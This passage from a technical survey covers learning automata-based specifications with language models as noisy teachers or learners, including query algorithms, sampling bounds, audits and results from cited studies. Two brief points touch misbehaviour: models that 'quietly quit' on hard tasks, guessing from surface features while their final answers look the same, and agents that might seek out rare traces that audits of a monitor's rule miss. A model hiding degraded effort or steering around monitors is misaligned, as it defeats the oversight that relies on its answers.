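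Another experiment supports this explanation. Ye and colleagues randomly replaced individual actions in a trace before the teacher judged it. They proved for some automata that this almost surely leaves errors with no computable pattern, but their proof didn't apply to the rest. When the teacher was wrong on 0.05% to 0.1% of traces, the learned automaton was about 11 times as accurate as the teacher in the first group, but only 1.2 times as accurate in the second.

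They also tested a teacher halfway between two automata. One automaton rejected every trace with a certain opening, the other accepted them all, and the teacher accepted a random half. Over about 300 pairs, the learned automaton was on average somewhat closer to the stricter one, which Ye and colleagues take as evidence that the algorithm can partly eliminate bad behavior. But the teacher's answers support both automata equally, so any preference must come from the algorithm. The published distances are also puzzling, because the teacher's distances to the two automata should add up to at least the distance between them, but come to only 84% to 88% of it.

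### Equal error rates, different outcomes

The halfway teacher's four errors on 81 traces hid the meaning of the approval rule. Four random errors would all fall among the eight disputed traces only about once in 23,800 cases.

A less accurate teacher can even be more useful. Suppose a learner must choose between the approval rule and permanent approval, and asks the teacher about the 41 five-step traces on which they disagree. A teacher with the misreading is wrong on 17% of all five-step traces and leads the learner to the wrong rule every time. A teacher that errs at random 20% of the time misleads a learner who takes the majority of the 41 answers only about once in 120,000 runs.

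Results with real language models also show that the average error rate isn't enough to predict how well a learner will do. When Chen and colleagues had a model check its own reasoning, its error rate was 4.4%, and CAPAL learned 67.9% of the automata exactly. When they gave the model contrasting examples instead, its error rate was slightly higher, at 4.7%, but CAPAL learned 82.1%. If the test set had 28 automata, as the published fractions suggest, the difference is only four automata and could be chance. These results don't establish whether language models err in patterns, which would require measuring their answers directly.

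Random spot checks are a poor way to find a misreading. If the disputed situation comes up in one trace in 500, a random sample of 300 traces has a 55% chance of missing it. Asking about ars can reveal whether the teacher treats approval as permanent, but someone has to think of that misreading first.

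## Who confirms that the specification is right

The teacher that treated approval as permanent answered 17 membership queries correctly, but it also answered the equivalence query, and that answer led the learner away from the correct automaton. The exactness guarantees of L*, LearnAnyway and CAPAL all assume that whoever accepts the final proposal is right about it.

Who can confirm a specification depends on what makes it right. A specification of a network protocol is right if it matches what the running program does, which engineers can check by running the program. A specification of a language model's own behavior is right if it matches the model's outputs. The approval rule is right if it forbids what its author meant to forbid, and no program contains that information. In *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples*, Ozaki compares the learner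 to a doctor, who can ask a patient about a fever but could not sensibly ask the patient to confirm the diagnosis.

### Random tests against a running system

Even a running system can't answer an equivalence query directly, because it handles one trace at a time and there are infinitely many. In 1988, Angluin analyzed a substitute that an earlier method for learning grammars had used. The learner draws random traces from a fixed distribution, runs the system on each and compares the outcome with the proposed specification. The first disagreement is the counterexample. If the learner finds none in the traces it drew, it stops and keeps the proposal.

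Each new proposal is another chance for a bad one to slip through, so the number of tests has to grow. For the i-th proposal, the learner runs

q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

tests, rounded up. A proposal that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of traces passes a single test with probability at most 1 − ε. It passes all q_i tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i), which is no more than e^(−ε·q_i) = δ/2^i. Over all proposals these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The learner therefore meets the approximate standard, and it doesn't need to know in advance how many proposals it will make.

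For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first proposal takes 369 tests, the second 439 and the twentieth 1,686. All twenty together take about 20,600 tests. If a limit of 20 proposals is known in advance, the learner can divide δ evenly among them and needs only 600 tests for each, or 12,000 in all.

These numbers are modest for a program that runs in milliseconds, but if ε is too large, the tests can easily miss rare violations. In the earlier example, an agent sends something without approval in one of every thousand traces, and L* begins by proposing that everything is allowed. There is a 69% chance that none of the 369 tests contains a violation, in which case the learner stops with that first proposal. With ε = 0.05%, the first proposal takes 7,378 tests, and the chance of missing every violation drops to about one in 1,600.

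### Counterexamples that nobody chose to be unhelpful

Random tests cannot guarantee that a specification is exactly right, but they tend to return better counterexamples than the worst-case proofs assume. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study how much this helps. They call a source of counterexamples symmetric if its choice depends only on the two specifications it compares, not on which is the proposal and which is the target. For example, a source is symmetric if it returns a random input on which the two disagree, or always returns the first such input in a fixed order.

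If the target rule allows exactly one trace of length 20 over two actions, and the learner may propose only rules of this kind, a malicious teacher can always return the trace that the proposal wrongly allows. The learner may then again need over a million proposals. But a wrong proposal and the target differ on only two traces, the one each of them allows. If the teacher picks between these two at random, it returns the target's trace half the time, which reveals the target, so the learner needs about three proposals on average.

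Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any finite class of specifications, the expected number of proposals a learner needs with a symmetric source is on the order of the class's Littlestone dimension. Some symmetric source forces the learner to make that many. This dimension is the depth of the deepest tree of yes-or-no questions in which every possible sequence of answers fits some specification in the class. A tree of depth d has 2^d branches and needs a different specification for each, so the dimension can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of specifications. For automata with 20 states and 10 actions, that limit is about 884.

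The learner in this theorem asks no membership queries. With a trustworthy source of ordinary counterexamples, it could in principle ignore a language model's unreliable membership answers and still finish after hundreds of proposals. However, the theorem doesn't limit computing time, and a learner can't go through every candidate when the number of candidates has 267 digits.

Braverman and colleagues also assume that every counterexample is genuine, and they let the environment accept a proposal before it is exactly right. In their motivating example, a company updates a language model when users flag bad responses, and the model may still be wrong after users stop flagging them.

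### Missed counterexamples

A check can miss a counterexample that exists. Chen and colleagues simulated this for CAPAL by making the check miss with a fixed probability of up to 10%, independently each time the proposed automaton was wrong. CAPAL still found the right automaton in typically 80% to 95% of runs, and the number of queries hardly changed.

A single miss ends the run, so the result depends on how many wrong proposals the learner makes before it reaches the target. If the chance of missing each wrong proposal is p, a learner that makes w of them reaches the target with probability (1 − p)^w. At p = 10%, that is 90% for one wrong proposal and 81% for two, which fits the reported range if the targets were small. A target with 20 states can require 19 wrong proposals, which lowers the probability to 14%.

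Chen and colleagues then let CAPAL accept a proposal only after four checks in a row found no error. This lowered the probability of overlooking a wrong proposal from p to p⁴, or one in 10,000 at p = 10%. At that rate, even a run with 19 wrong proposals would succeed 99.8% of the time. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%.

The fourth power is correct only because the simulated misses were independent. Misses in random testing are also independent if every check draws new traces, but four checks are then equivalent to one check with four times as many tests. Misses caused by a gap in the test generator recur in every check. For example, if the generator never produces a trace in which the agent reads a confidential file after getting an approval, its tests can't distinguish the approval rule from permanent approval, however often the learner runs them. If gaps like this account for half of a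 10% miss rate, four checks reduce the rate to about 5%, and more checks can't reduce it below 5%.

The simulation left out the opposite fault, in which the check rejects a correct proposal and returns a false counterexample. This could be worse than a miss, because CAPAL and LearnAnyway both use counterexamples to correct other answers, and neither can correct a false counterexample.

A check that deserves this trust can be hard to find, as Chen and colleagues' motivating example shows. A designer describes a city's driving conventions in words, a language model judges whether example drives follow them, and a driving simulator searches for counterexamples. The simulator can establish that a car didn't stop at a certain corner, but whether it should have stopped depends on the designer's description. If someone has already programmed the conventions into the simulator, it can check that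 too, but then much of the specification already exists.

### Learning what the model itself does

If the target is the language model's own behavior, its answers can't be wrong because they define the target, as in the Lean proof. As long as the answers don't change and some finite automaton fits them, the classical theorems about L* apply again. Exact learning is then possible in principle, but someone still has to answer the equivalence queries, and in practice the learner uses samples instead.

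Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, extract an automaton for a language model's support, the set of strings it can generate. Language models usually give every next symbol a nonzero probability, so identifying the support requires a cutoff for which symbols count. In their experiments, a symbol counts if it is at least 5% as probable as the most likely one.

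A model generates only strings that it allows, so these examples alone can't reveal what it forbids. Every string from a model that follows the approval rule is consistent with the proposal "everything is allowed". The learner therefore also checks which symbols the model would have accepted at each step. After r, the model would accept another r or an a but not an s, so the single trace r refutes that proposal. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that strings labeled with the accepted next symbols can always distinguish two different rules, provided the target allows at least one string.

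Their algorithm extends L* by turning a disagreement about a next symbol into an ordinary counterexample. If the proposed automaton permits s after r and the model doesn't, the learner completes rs to a trace that the automaton accepts and the model rejects. If the model permits a symbol that the automaton rules out, the learner has the model continue the string from there. The learner stops once its automaton matches all the labels in a random sample of the model's strings.

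The guarantee is approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the automaton gets every label right on all but a fraction ε of the strings that the model generates. Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that exact learning is possible, but it requires correct answers to two kinds of equivalence query. An advantage of the approximate version is that nobody has to invent a distribution of test traces, because the model's own output is the natural distribution for predicting what the model will do.

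The researchers tested the algorithm on small models they had trained on eleven artificial languages, whose automata had between 2 and 86 states. About 100 strings were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting depth, including those with the largest automata.

One of the imperfectly trained models had learned from strings with an odd number of ones, which an automaton needs only two states to recognize. The automaton extracted from the model was much larger, and comparing it with the correct one revealed strings that the model handled wrongly. Every string sampled from the model was correct, so the evidence of these errors came from steps that the model would have accepted but hadn't taken in those samples. Plain L*, which used only yes-or-no labels, found no disagreement on this model and missed the problem.

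A model can produce a clean sample while following a faulty rule, and extraction can reveal the fault. But the researchers needed the correct automaton to recognize it as a fault, and they had that automaton because they had designed the languages. The method is also far from practical for large models. Poorly trained models tended to have supports with thousands of states, and the algorithm became slow after finding about a thousand. The work also grows with the number of symbols, which for ordinary text is the size of the model's whole vocabulary.

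Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, extracted rules instead of automata. A Horn rule has the form "if all these conditions hold, then so does this one". The learner turned combinations of gender, occupation, period and place into sentences, and language models of the BERT family, an older type that fills in missing words, classified them. In place of an equivalence query, the learner compared its rules with the model's answers on a random batch of sentences. The rules revealed gender biases about occupations, in line with earlier studies of the same models. Such rules are the findings of a study of bias, but someone who wanted facts about occupations would have to count them as errors.

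A model's answers may not fit the format that the learning algorithm uses. If they amount to "a nurse is a man or a woman", for instance, no set of Horn rules can express them, because that rule has two alternative conclusions. The classical algorithm for Horn rules may then run forever. Blum and colleagues look for the strongest set of Horn rules that the model's answers satisfy. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if few answers fall outside the format, but can take exponential time otherwise. The rules it finds describe only the part of the model's behavior that Horn rules can capture. Ozaki reports a similar difficulty in experiments on recurrent neural networks, where the answers sometimes matched no finite automaton.

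Ozaki gives reasons to query a model in this way. Its training data may be secret, training a new model for comparison may cost too much, and the model may have learned something different from what the data contain. Researchers have also begun to extract ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate, from language models, and found that the models' answers correlate with ontologies written by engineers.

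An ontology extracted from a language model is meant to describe the world rather than the model, so the model's answers can be wrong. The same is true of an approval rule extracted from a model and installed in a monitor. If the model wrongly answers that approval is permanent, a rule that copies its answers exactly will also be wrong.

### When the same model also labels the tests

For a rule that exists only as a sentence in a policy, the obvious shortcut is to draw random traces and let the language model label them. How far this can be trusted follows from a short argument. Call the share of traces on which the proposal differs from the model's labels the disagreement, and the share on which the labels differ from the author's intention the model's error. If the proposal is wrong about a trace, the model's label must differ from either the proposal or the intention, because there are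 only two possible answers. Therefore

true error ≤ disagreement + model's error,

with all three measured on the same distribution of traces.

The true error can be smaller than this sum. When the proposal disagrees with a wrong label, the proposal is right, so that trace counts towards both terms of the sum but not towards the true error. With a disagreement of 1% and a model error of 4%, the true error is between 3% and 5%, and it is 3% if every disagreement corrects one of the model's mistakes. If the disagreement is zero, the specification has the same error rate as the model.

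Tests that the model labels can measure, with any precision, how often the proposed specification disagrees with the model, but not how often the model is wrong. If both wrongly treat approval as permanent, a million tests will show perfect agreement.

Angluin's stopping rule also fails when the labels contain errors, even random ones. Suppose the proposal is correct and each label has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 369 labels agree with the proposal is 2.5%, so the learner will almost certainly receive a false counterexample and reject the correct proposal.

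Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed how to deal with random errors. They no longer require perfect agreement and choose the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability η below 1/2, independently of everything else. By the same calculation as in CAPAL's same-state test, a candidate that is wrong on a fraction d of traces disagrees with a label with probability

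η + d(1 − 2η).

The target has d = 0 and disagrees at rate η. Any candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε or more disagrees at a rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher, so with enough labels the target will stand out. If there are N candidates and the learner knows an upper limit η_b on the error rate, with η_b also below 1/2, it is enough to draw

m ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

labeled traces. The best-fitting candidate is then wrong on less than a fraction ε of traces, with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula again comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with half the gap as the margin, and the union bound over all candidates contributes the logarithm of N.

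There are 157,464 automata with three states and three actions. With ε and δ both 5%, 300 labeled traces are enough if every label is correct. If up to 10% of the labels may be wrong, the formula requires 19,570. For 20 states and 10 actions, it requires about 771,000, which is surprisingly few for so many candidates. Laird had already derived a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

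Angluin and Laird proved that finding the best-fitting candidate is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in general, even for rules that just list features an example must have. For some classes of rules, they found a faster method that avoids the full search.

They also showed that the learner can estimate the error rate η without anyone checking the labels, because the lowest rate at which any candidate disagrees with the labels is close to η. This works only if the errors are random. If a model consistently but wrongly treats approval as permanent, and that rule is among the candidates, the lowest disagreement rate is zero, and so is the estimated error rate.

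The method can also fail with less consistent errors. In an example from the same paper, the target allows two traces. The common one comes up 90% of the time, and its label is wrong with probability 48%. The rare one comes up 10% of the time, and its label is wrong with probability 60%. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, and the correct rule disagrees with all of them. A rule that forbids the rare trace disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so the method chooses that rule instead. It would make the same mistake if the common trace's labels were always right. In that case 94% of all labels would be correct, but the correct rule would disagree with 6% of them and the wrong rule with only 4%.

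### What a human audit adds

A person who knows the intended rule can measure the true error directly. Suppose the rule's author checks 300 random traces and finds the specification right on all of them. If it were wrong on 1% of traces, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the author can conclude with 95% confidence that the error is below about 1%. This bound holds regardless of the language model's mistakes, but it assumes that the author judged the traces correctly.

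If the author judges N traces and finds no fault, the error is at most about 3/N at this level of confidence. One fault among 300 traces raises the limit to 1.6%. To show that the error is below 0.1%, the author has to judge 2,995 traces without finding a fault. At a minute per trace, that takes 50 hours, compared with five hours for 300 traces.

The traces must be new to the learner, because a specification fitted to certain traces will do well on them. If the author finds a fault and someone corrects the specification, the next audit needs a new sample for the same reason.

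The author can also audit the model's labels instead of the specification. If 300 random labels are all correct, the model's error on that distribution is below about 1%. The learner can then easily test each proposal against thousands of further labels. If a given proposal agrees with 3,000 such labels and disagrees with none, the earlier inequality puts its true error below about 1.1%. The confidence is 90%, because either of the two estimates can fail. This limit is slightly weaker than a direct audit's, but the author can reuse one label audit for many proposals, as long as the model, the prompt and the distribution stay the same.

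Both kinds of audit cover only the distribution from which the traces come, so they don't protect against an agent that seeks out rare traces. But the auditor can choose a more useful distribution than everyday work. The approval rule is about sending after reading, so the author could draw all 300 traces from those in which the agent reads a confidential file and later sends something. If these make up 5% of ordinary traces, a clean result limits errors of this kind to 1% of that 5%, or 0.05% of all traces.

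This choice also makes a misreading much easier to catch. If permanent approval gives the wrong verdict on one ordinary trace in 500, it does so on one in 25 of the selected ones. The chance that it gives the right verdict on all 300 selected traces is then about one in 200,000. The author can choose this sample knowing only what the rule is about, without having thought of permanent approval.

A person can get even more from a single answer if there are two candidate specifications, for instance from two language models. A program can compare two finite automata completely and find the shortest trace on which they differ, much as Bhattamishra and colleagues did to find their models' mistakes. For the approval rule and permanent approval, that trace is ars. The author then only has to answer one membership query, whether an agent that got approval before it read the file may send something.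 This comparison won't reveal a mistake that both models make.

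## How language models answer membership queries

To measure how often a language model answers membership queries wrongly, researchers need rules with undisputed right answers. Textbook exercises on finite automata provide such rules. Each rule can be stated in one sentence, and a small automaton can decide every case. For example, one exercise asks for an automaton that accepts every sequence with an even number of a's, and another asks for one that accepts the binary numbers divisible by three.

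### Five ways of asking

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the teacher for rules of this kind and compared five ways of getting an answer from it.

The simplest prompt contains the rule, the list of symbols, the sequence and an instruction to answer True or False. The second includes an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The third adds a verification pass, because the model's answer sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In this pass, a second call checks whether the reasoning fits the rule and the sequence. If the reasoning fits but the answer is wrong, the program reverses the answer. If the reasoning doesn't fit, the program revises the prompt and queries the model again.

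The fourth prompt shows the model two contrasting examples. Suppose the rule is that a sequence must start with a, and the learner asks about abbbbb. The most similar earlier query might be bbbbbb, which is forbidden and could mislead the model if shown alone. The program therefore also shows an allowed sequence, here a. It chooses the pair using an automaton built from past counterexamples. Those come from an equivalence teacher that is never wrong, so this prompt's low error rate is partly due to that teacher.

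In the fifth method, the model writes a short program from the description of the rule, and the program answers all the membership queries.

The table gives the error rates and the number of automata that each algorithm learned exactly, out of 28.

| Method | Wrong answers | L* | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or False only | 15.6% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
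| reasoning and verification | 4.4% | 12 | 13 | 20 | 19 |
| reasoning and contrasting examples | 4.7% | 15 | 16 | 20 | 23 |
| checking program | 1.3% | 19 | 21 | 22 | 26 |

Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper describes a set of 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, but the table of results almost certainly describes the 28 textbook exercises used in their 2024 preprint. A share of 200 automata would be a multiple of 0.5%, whereas the published shares, which include 10.7% and 42.9%, are all multiples of 1/28. The first four error rates and the matching results for L* and TTT also appear in the preprint. The table is therefore no evidence about rules with 50 states.

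The first four error rates are each based on 1,040 to 1,390 answers. That is enough to show that reasoning helps a lot, but the difference between 4.4% and 4.7% could easily be chance. The results for LearnAnyway are harder to trust. The later paper reports 50% to 71% with the three reasoning prompts, while the preprint reported 83.3% for each, and no whole number out of 28 gives 83.3%.

Models have become much better at mathematics and programming since 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best current models would score. The order of the rows is more likely to hold, because each method addresses a different source of error.

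### Mistakes of calculation

Some wrong answers occur when the model interprets the rule correctly but makes a mistake applying it. This can happen even with an unambiguous rule such as divisibility by three. Each new binary digit doubles the number and adds zero or one, so an automaton needs only three states to check divisibility, one for each remainder.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, about a series of such numbers, 30 times each. For several of them, the wrong answer came up more often than the right one. These are persistent errors, which a majority vote would not correct. But 30 answers is a small sample. If the model is right exactly half the time on a number, it will still give ten or fewer right answers out of 30 about 5% of the time, so the cases just below 50% may not be persistent errors.

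The wrong answers were clustered on particular numbers. Errors in the textbook exercises were probably concentrated in certain exercises too. With a truthful teacher, TTT needed 925 membership queries, apparently for the whole set, or an average of 33 per exercise. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 6.8%, only 10% of runs with 33 queries would be free of mistakes, yet TTT learned 43% of the automata. Part of this gap could also arise because easy exercises take far fewer than 33 queries.

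Chen and colleagues report only averages, so their data don't show whether long sequences or nested rules cause more errors. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied both sequence length and grammar size. They gave eight models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar generates the string, which is a membership query with the whole grammar in the prompt. The grammars were context-free, a type that can describe brackets nested to any depth, which finite automata cannot. They had up to 500 rules, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

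Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings. On the larger grammars, all of them fell to near-chance accuracy, including o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The forbidden strings were random sequences of symbols, which should be easier to reject than the many almost-valid traces that a learner such as L* asks about.

Petty and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning. As the task grew harder, the models wrote less and switched from working through the grammar to guessing from superficial features. The researchers call this "quiet quitting", since someone who sees only the final yes or no will not notice the change. A learning algorithm receives only that answer, so it cannot detect the change either.

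The size of this effect doesn't carry over to finite automata. A standard parsing algorithm takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so going from 10 rules and 10 symbols to 500 rules and 50 symbols multiplies the work by 6,250. Following a finite automaton takes one step per action, so a 50-action trace takes only five times as much work as a 10-action one. Still, a language model has more chances to make a mistake in tracking the state over 50 actions than over 10.

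Errors that become more common as traces get longer are a problem for the algorithms in earlier sections. CAPAL's same-state test needed 251 suffixes to distinguish two states of the approval rule at an error rate of 10%. Only 121 suffixes have four actions or fewer, so more than half of the 251 must be longer, and the model's answers are likely to be less accurate on the longer traces.

The errors may also favor one answer. Petty and colleagues found that a model's accuracy often differed a lot between strings that belonged to the language and strings that didn't. If a model tends to answer no whenever a trace is too long to follow, its errors will fit a rule that forbids long traces, and a learner could mistake that rule for the target.

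### A checking program as the teacher

The fifth method has the language model write a program that checks traces against a rule. A program doesn't lose track of its position in a long trace, and language models are good at writing simple checks, such as the one line of code that tests whether a number is divisible by three. This method also needs only one model call per rule, compared with 29 to 53 for the other methods.

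*L*LM* rejected the use of model-written code in 2024 for three reasons. Running the code is a security risk, the code may crash or never finish, and the model may invent parts of the task that the description leaves open. An isolated environment and a time limit address the first two objections. The third remains because a program does not correct the model's misreading of the task, which is a separate source of error from miscalculation.

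For the approval rule, a model might write this:

```python
def allowed(trace):
    has_read = False
    approved = False
    for action in trace:
        if action == "r":
            has_read = True
        elif action == "a":
            approved = True
        elif action == "s" and has_read and not approved:
            return False
    return True
```

The code gives the right answer for ras, rs and rsa, but it wrongly allows ars because it never sets `approved` back to `False` when the agent reads another file. One more line under the first condition would fix this.

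When a model answers each query separately, it might get ars wrong and rars right, and a learner could use that inconsistency to detect the error. The program, however, gets every trace of this kind wrong in the same way. This makes the model's misreading a patterned error, which neither repetition nor CAPAL's same-state test can detect.

The results for the 28 exercises suggest that such faults are common even when the average error rate is low. L* learned all 28 automata from a perfect teacher but only 19 from the programs. A program without faults would have given the same answers as the perfect teacher, so at least nine programs must have answered at least one query wrongly, although only 1.3% of all answers were wrong. If all 28 programs answered the same number of queries and only nine made errors, those nine were wrong about 4% of the time on average.

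CAPAL still learned 26 of the automata because the exact equivalence teacher returned counterexamples that exposed the faults. Without that teacher, any learner would at best have reproduced the faulty programs.

A program written by a language model can already check traces, and a person can read ten lines of code more easily than thousands of separate answers. If the program needs only a fixed amount of memory, a learning algorithm can also derive an automaton from it. Software can then compare that automaton with one learned from a second program, which the model wrote from a differently worded policy.

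### Allowing the answer "unsure"

The model can't work out the right answer to some queries because the description doesn't cover them. *L*LM* tested what happens when the model is allowed to respond that it can't determine the answer.

A simulated robot moves over a grid of 64 tiles, some of them colored. It has to reach a yellow tile to recharge and must never touch red lava. If it gets wet on a blue tile, it must dry off on a green one before it recharges. This last rule has the same form as the approval rule, with getting wet in place of reading, drying off in place of approval and recharging in place of sending. The teacher was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, which answered up to 32 queries in each round.

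The learner also had two demonstrations of the robot doing the task. In one, wind pushes the robot off course into the water, and it then makes a detour instead of going straight to the recharging tile. The detour would be unnecessary if the robot were allowed to recharge while wet. Software used such clues to guess which sequences of tiles were forbidden, and passed the guesses to the learner as labeled examples. Some runs could therefore leave the drying rule out of the model's instructions to test whether the demonstrations could replace it.

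The researchers scored each automaton by its size and by how unlikely the demonstrations would be if it were the true rule. Without any queries to the model, no run reached the score of the correct automaton in the rounds available. More queries led to better scores, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. Even when the instructions stated all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds with the demonstrations to find a good one. The paper gives no error rate for Mixtral's answers about these plainly stated rules, but the answers were evidently not reliable enough alone.

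The option to answer "unsure" was added because Mixtral often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then answered yes or no anyway. Allowing this third answer improved the results, most of all when the learner was L*. The larger improvement with L* is puzzling, because L* cannot leave an entry blank, and the program turned every "unsure" into a no.

A plausible explanation is that "no" is usually the right answer in this task. Of the 64 possible sequences of three colored tiles, 51 break at least one of the three rules. The same policy would do badly on short traces under the approval rule, which allows 21 of the 27 three-step traces. The finding therefore doesn't show that "don't know" answers help L* in general.

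The evidence is better for the other learner in the study, which does skip unsure answers. It looks for two small automata that both fit everything it knows and asks about a sequence on which they differ. If the model is unsure, the learner asks something else. It did at least as well as L* in every setting. The researchers attribute this to L* asking many questions only to complete its table, each of which risks a wrong answer that makes the automaton larger than necessary.

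Mixtral can answer a query correctly without checking all the rules. In a published sample of the dialogue, it answers seven queries, all correctly, but each time it says it will check every rule, then checks one and stops. For yellow followed by two blues, it notes that there is no red and answers yes. None of the seven sequences has a yellow after a blue, so the drying rule never applies.

The program also keeps earlier questions and replies in the prompt, so the stored answer about a trace can depend on what the learner asked before it.

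### Consistency in newer models

More recent models are much more reliable on short factual questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two tests of how well models ask questions. Both tests needed dependable teacher models, so they audited the teachers first.

In the first test, a game of twenty questions, the teacher knows a hidden object and answers "yes", "no" or "pass", where "pass" means the question has no clear answer for that object. In the second test, a model asks about a patient, and the teacher decides which item of a clinical guideline the question matches, or replies "not sure" if it matches none.

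| Check | Twenty questions | Clinical matching |
|---|---|---|
| same reply when asked again | 92–96% | 94–98% |
| same reply from two different models | 93–94% | 94% |
| comparison with human judgment | 91–96% agreement | 88% correct, 5% borderline, 7% clearly wrong |

Most of the changed replies moved to or from "pass" or "not sure", and few went from yes to no. This kind of inconsistency is less harmful for a learner that can leave a question open, since an omission is easier to handle than a wrong answer. When the models disagreed with each other, the question was usually about a borderline case. Two models answered no when asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, while a third model and the human annotator answered yes. The trace rsa is also borderline, because the answer depends on whether late approval counts as approval.

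Huang and colleagues report an error rate of 0.1% for GPT-5-mini on clear questions. They compared its answers with those of two stronger models on 1,669 questions to which both had given the same definite answer. This excludes questions on which the stronger models disagreed or that either would not answer, and an error made by all three models counts as correct. An error rate of 0.1% would still be low enough for plain L* to learn a small rule. At that rate, a run of 50 queries would have a 95% chance of containing no error, but the chance would fall to 1% for 4,500 queries.

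The clinical test shows why consistency is a weak sign of correctness. When the researchers repeated an input, GPT-5-mini's reply changed in fewer than 3% of cases, yet 7% of the 200 replies they audited manually were clearly wrong. Even if every unstable reply had been wrong, more than half of the errors would have recurred on a second attempt. The exact share is uncertain because the sample contained only 14 errors, but most of them seem to be persistent.

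When the teacher made these errors, it tended to accept a related question as if it were the one in the guideline. In one case, it responded to a question about the type of hair loss with the answer to a question about how long the hair loss had lasted. A model that makes this kind of error might well accept approval for one file as approval for another, if the learner's traces distinguished between files.

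The audit doesn't test state tracking or changes in wording, both of which matter for membership queries. Each question in the game concerns a single fact about a single object, so the teacher never has to track a state through a sequence, and all the repeated questions had identical wording. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that wording matters a great deal, since changing only the instructions cut GPT-4o's error rate by more than half.

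It's also unclear how often models would answer "unsure" when they should. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with one to three missing facts and asked how many were missing. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but a model that always reported a missing fact would have done just as well, because no problem was complete. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too few about four times as often as too many.

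In a membership query, the model must answer yes or no and isn't asked whether any information is missing, but it will often choose sensibly. When Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model only the opening information of medical cases and required it to pick an answer, it was right in 58% to 69% of them, compared with 86% to 91% when it had full information. If forced to answer yes or no about rsa, a model would similarly rely on what it knows about offices. Its answer might match the one the author would have given, but it would not be based on the author's sentence.

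### When the model is the learner

The roles can also be reversed, so that the language model proposes specifications and an exact program checks them. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested this with regular expressions, which are formulas that describe the same sets of traces as finite automata. For example, the approval rule can be written as `(a|s|rr*a)*r*`. The bar means "or", and the star means that the part before it may occur zero or more times. One star is inside another, so the nesting depth is two.

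The model receives labeled strings and proposes an expression. The teacher converts the proposal and the target into automata, checks whether they are equivalent, and returns strings on which they differ. The teacher answers only equivalence queries, and always correctly.

The hardest expressions over three letters had a nesting depth of four. With randomly chosen examples instead of counterexamples, the open model gpt-oss-120B found the target in 3.2% of runs. Counterexamples raised this to 23.8%. The rate reached 38.1% when the model also had to explain what was wrong with its last attempt and repair proposals that failed a check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 85.7% of these tasks with the full method. At depth one, gpt-oss-120B rose from 50.8% to 100%.

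Letting the teacher return patterns instead of single strings as counterexamples also raised the success rate at depth two from 47.6% to 85.7%. A pattern such as `S[0-9]#run` stands for ten strings that the proposal gets wrong for the same reason.

The repair step was necessary because the model often proposed expressions that contradicted examples in its own prompt, whereas L* never proposes a hypothesis that contradicts the examples it has seen. All the targets had between three and nine states, so L* would have found each of them after at most eight counterexamples. However, L* would also have needed truthful answers to membership queries, which the language model did not have.

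A language model's mistakes do less damage when it is the learner than when it answers membership queries. The teacher rejects a learner's wrong proposal, so the mistake uses up only one round. The run may end without a result, but it cannot end with the teacher accepting a wrong expression. A model that answers membership queries has no such check unless someone else confirms the final specification.

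The exact teacher in these experiments had the target expression to compare against, but the approval rule has no such expression until someone writes one. Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher can also work from test cases or from known properties of the target. Under the approval rule, for example, a violation can never be undone. A program can easily check whether a proposed automaton has this property, and the check would reject the seven-state automaton that forbids ras but allows rass. It would not reject permanent approval, because violations last forever under that rule too. To reject permanent approval, the teacher also needs a correctly labeled test case such as the trace ars.

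## How accurate the specifications that language models write are

Most specifications that language models write today involve no queries. The model reads a description and writes the whole rule at once, as a logical formula, a function contract or policy code. GPT-4o wrote its checking programs for the textbook exercises this way, but a learner then built automata from the programs' answers, and an exact equivalence teacher corrected the mistakes. When a model writes a rule for direct use, there is usually no such teacher to correct it.

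### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if it allows something it should forbid, and too strong if it forbids something it should allow. As a version of the approval rule, permanent approval is too weak because it allows ars. The faulty automaton in which approval never lifts the ban is too strong. The prior-approval rule has both faults, because it allows ars and forbids ras.

Most measurements concern contracts for single functions rather than rules about traces. A contract has a precondition, which states what inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what outputs are acceptable. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. A postcondition that only requires a 20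 at the returned position is too weak, because it also accepts positions 2 and 3. A precondition that requires every number to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it excludes this list.

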